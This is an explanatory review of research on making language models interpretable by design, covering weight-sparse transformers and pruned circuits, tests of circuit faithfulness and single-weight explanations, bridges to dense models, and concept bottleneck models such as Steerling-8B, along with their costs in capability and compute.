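The result is the smallest circuit the search can find with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.15) ≈ 86% for the right continuation. Circuit size is the number of edges, or nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. The interpretability score is the geometric mean of circuit size over the 20 tasks, and lower is better. In a reverse test, switching off only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task.

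### Closing a quotation mark

In one task, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one unit is active on an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.
2. A later attention head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, and gives the most weight to the best matches. Here the query is constant and the key comes from the first unit, so most of the weight goes to the opening quotation mark.
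3. The head copies a "value" from the tokens it gives weight to. Here the value comes from the second unit, so the current token receives a positive number after a double mark and a negative number after a single one.
4. A positive number makes a closing double mark more likely, and a negative number makes a closing single mark more likely.

Suppose there are ten earlier tokens, and the match between query and key is 6 for the quotation mark and 0 for the other nine. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the match, so the mark gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + 9) ≈ 0.98 of the weight. If its value is +2 and the other values are 0, the current token receives about 1.96.

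The two MLP units and the head's two channels have only 41 edges in the whole model, 9 of them in the circuit. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that researchers could understand such a circuit without data from the task.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. The average falls as the list gets longer, so a long nested list should look like a flat one. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from one open bracket among ten. The unpruned model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar capability. This successful prediction is better evidence for the circuit than its small size. But the circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network,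 and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily trace it without data from the task.

### The measured frontier

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with an ordinary, dense model that predicts code about equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. They also varied the training:

| Change | Prediction of code | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
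| more weights at zero, same total number of weights | worse | smaller |
| wider model, same number of nonzero weights | better | smaller |
| more training text | better | generally larger |

The first change moves a model along the frontier, while the second shifts the frontier. A wider model has more places to put the same number of nonzero weights. Specifying the position of one weight takes about 23.3 bits with 10 million possible places and 26.6 bits with 100 million. Ten times as many places therefore add only about 3.3 bits per weight, which suggests that the gains may shrink as the model grows.

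Part of the 16-fold difference may come from measuring circuit size in edges. The search removes nodes, and every nonzero weight between two remaining nodes counts as an edge. If a circuit has 20 nodes in one layer and 20 in the next, a dense model has 400 edges between them, while a sparse one might have 25. The sparse circuit would then count as 16 times smaller, even though both circuits have the same number of nodes to interpret.

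Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both in training and in use. Modern chips are fastest at multiplying full blocks of numbers, so they gain little from zeros scattered through a matrix. Many units also become permanently inactive during training. Better methods could reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones. A later post on the method, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls the compute needed for training "a terrible cost".

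In the scaling fit of Madsen and colleagues for ordinary next-token models, loss is proportional to compute^(−0.060). With that exponent, a model that uses compute 100 times less efficiently has a loss 100^0.060 ≈ 1.32 times as high at equal compute, and one that is 1,000 times less efficient has a loss about 1.51 times as high. These figures are rough because the exponent comes from web text, not code. They suggest that capability falls substantially unless the developer can pay for the extra compute.

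### Can a small circuit be wrong?

A circuit explains a model only if the full model uses the same computation. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work on simple stories instead of code. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori measured circuit size in nodes, so the sparse models' advantage is not just that they have fewer edges between the same nodes.

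Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. There was no reason for the full model to have learned the nonsense rule, so the pruning must have built a circuit for it from parts with other uses.

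In another task, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The two people always had opposite genders in the examples used for pruning, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the first person's gender, which is the correct rule, or by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The second rule fails when both people have the same gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. In same-gender sentences, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the resulting circuits gave it a probability near zero, so they followed a rule that the full model did not.

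Some of this may be due to a change Drori made to the method. Drori set switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average because this usually gave much smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, even the "he" or "she" task needed about 100 nodes. Pruning also shrinks the activations that reach the model's final rescaling step, which then amplifies the few remaining signals. When Drori prevented this by fixing the scale at its value in the full model, circuits became much larger.

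These results show that circuit size is a poor score to optimise by itself. They do not show that sparse training fails, since the fault is in the search for circuits. Gao and colleagues also call circuit size only a proxy for human understanding. They interpreted three circuits by hand, which took about a day of work each, for tasks they chose because they looked simple.

### Can people explain single weights?

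Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without choosing a task. They set one nonzero weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'".

Two checks test each rule. Let L₀ be the model's normal loss and L₁ its loss without the weight. Let L_in be the loss when the weight is active only where the rule applies, and L_out the loss when it is active only where the rule does not apply. Then

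recovery = (L₁ − L_in) / (L₁ − L₀)

inverse = (L₁ − L_out) / (L₁ − L₀)

If removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and the other two losses are 2.001 and 2.009, recovery is 0.9 and inverse is 0.1. A weight passes if its best rule has a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25. The rule must also apply to at most half of all tokens, because otherwise a rule that always applies would pass for every weight.

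The table shows the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed on the text used to write the rules, on new text, and reliably across ten further samples:

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparse, Python (from Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| sparse, stories (from Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| dense, stories (from Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
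| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for the sparse models, which matches none of these columns. The last column is the most trustworthy and also shows the clearest difference between sparse and dense models. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the ranking.

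Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that people can explain the great majority of parameters in these sparse models, but that majority includes the weights that are zero. Drori's sparse and dense models have the same architecture. Of every 100 weights in the sparse model, about 98 are zero, 0.2 have a reliable rule and 1.8 remain unexplained. The dense model has about 98.5 unexplained weights per 100. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from having fewer nonzero weights to explain.

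A passing rule also identifies only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most rules describe a single token or its immediate neighbours, and none covers a condition like being inside an open string. The study doesn't match the sparse and dense models by performance, so it can't show how much capability a model loses in exchange for more readable weights.

### Bridges to an existing model

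Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which translate activations between the two models before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns dense activations into sparse ones, and a decoder, which does the reverse.

Besides next-token prediction, training aims to make the translated activations match the real ones. It also aims to make a run that starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other produce the same predictions as the dense model. The dense model's weights don't change, so it loses no capability.

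Gao and colleagues tested the bridges on a channel in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. They gave the models a string that opened with a double mark, computed the change that would give this channel the value it has after a single mark, and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A second channel, for lines of code that should end in a colon, had a weaker effect in the expected direction. The test was small, with two hand-picked channels and a four-layer dense model. It shows that a bridge can carry the right information about a concept, but not that the two models compute their answers in the same way.

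Dense models may also be easier to read than the case for sparse training assumes. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits traced through the MLP units of ordinary language models are as sparse as those traced through sparse autoencoder features. If better searches can find small circuits in ordinary models, there will be less reason to accept the loss of capability from sparse training.

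### Language models with named concepts

Concept bottleneck language models leave the network's connections dense and try to make its last step readable. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, first applied the idea to sorting texts. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, a program scores how well each text matches each concept, and a layer of the network learns to predict those scores. A linear layer then chooses the class. These are the accuracies for a small language model, RoBERTa:

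| Dataset | Ordinary model | Bottleneck | Bottleneck with corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentiment) | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| AG News (four topics) | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| DBpedia (14 classes) | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

The correction almost eliminates the loss of accuracy, but it relies on the true class labels. During training, it sets a concept's score to zero if ChatGPT listed that concept for a class other than the text's true one. A positive restaurant review, for example, never counts as "overpriced", even if it complains about the prices. The concept scores therefore partly encode the class, so the uncorrected gap of about one to five points may be a better estimate of how much accuracy is lost when the model predicts from concepts that mean what their names say.

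Generating text is harder, because no short list of concepts determines the next word. Sun and colleagues added a layer of unnamed units alongside the named ones in Llama-3-8B. They trained the unnamed units so that a classifier could not read the named concepts from them. This made it much easier to steer the text by changing a named unit. On news stories, for example, the share of generated texts on the chosen topic rose from 52% to 85%.

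Sun and colleagues judged quality by having an ordinary Llama-3-8B compute the perplexity of the generated text, where lower is better. The concept model did worse than an ordinary fine-tuned model on Yelp reviews (13.0 versus 6.6), news (18.3 versus 12.5) and SST2 (116 versus 85), and better only on DBpedia (37.6 versus 41.5). Sun and colleagues call these results similar, since incoherent text can reach about 500. But the concept models' only named concepts were the datasets' own classes, such as the four news topics, so nearly all other information about the next word had to pass through the unnamed units.

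*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) reports that protein language models trained with more than 700 concepts had perplexity comparable to that of ordinary models. The models ranged from 24 million to 3 billion parameters.

Guide Labs has made the strongest claims for general text. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) announced an 8-billion-parameter concept model "without sacrificing performance". Guide Labs' release statement for *Steerling-8B* (2026) more cautiously described the model as "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data. The full paper by Madsen and colleagues reports a shortfall of roughly 10%.

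The design of Steerling-8B helps to explain why the cost is low. Let h be the activations that an ordinary model would pass to its output layer. The concept module estimates a part k from the named concepts and a part u from the unnamed ones. It then passes on

k + u + r, where r = h − k − u

Because the sum is h again, the module removes no information when the finished model runs. Any loss of capability must come from training, which randomly drops some of the remainder r, adds loss terms for the concepts, and uses some of the compute for the module. In return, the score of every possible next token splits exactly into contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and the remainder. But the module sits after all the transformer layers, so it makes only Steerling-8B's last step readable and doesn't show the circuits that compute which concepts apply.

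### Does scaling remove the cost?

Scaling up weight-sparse models has so far improved the trade-off between capability and readability but not removed it. At each size that Gao and colleagues tested, zeroing more weights still made predictions worse. They have not managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than the 8 billion parameters of Steerling-8B. A year later, Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge. Gao and colleagues hope to reach the capability of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, or to train bridged sparse models only on narrow but important behaviour such as deception. They also acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case scaling would not make the circuits small.

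For named concepts, the evidence that the drop in capability stays small comes mostly from smaller models. Madsen and colleagues did not compare Steerling-8B with a version without the module, but they tested how well fits to their small models predicted its loss. The actual loss was 2.72, while the better of two fits predicted 2.61 and the other about 2.25. Both predictions were too low, which is a reason for caution about extending the fits to larger models.

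Milder constraints might reduce capability less than weight sparsity does while still making part of the computation readable. Barez and colleagues describe methods that train attention heads to attend to only a few tokens, either from the start or by fine-tuning an existing language model. Performance stays close to the original, and the resulting circuits have fewer intermediate parts. Codebook Features adds a bottleneck that the model learns without concept labels. According to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers have tested it only on relatively small models and a few tasks, so its effect on capability at larger scales is unknown.
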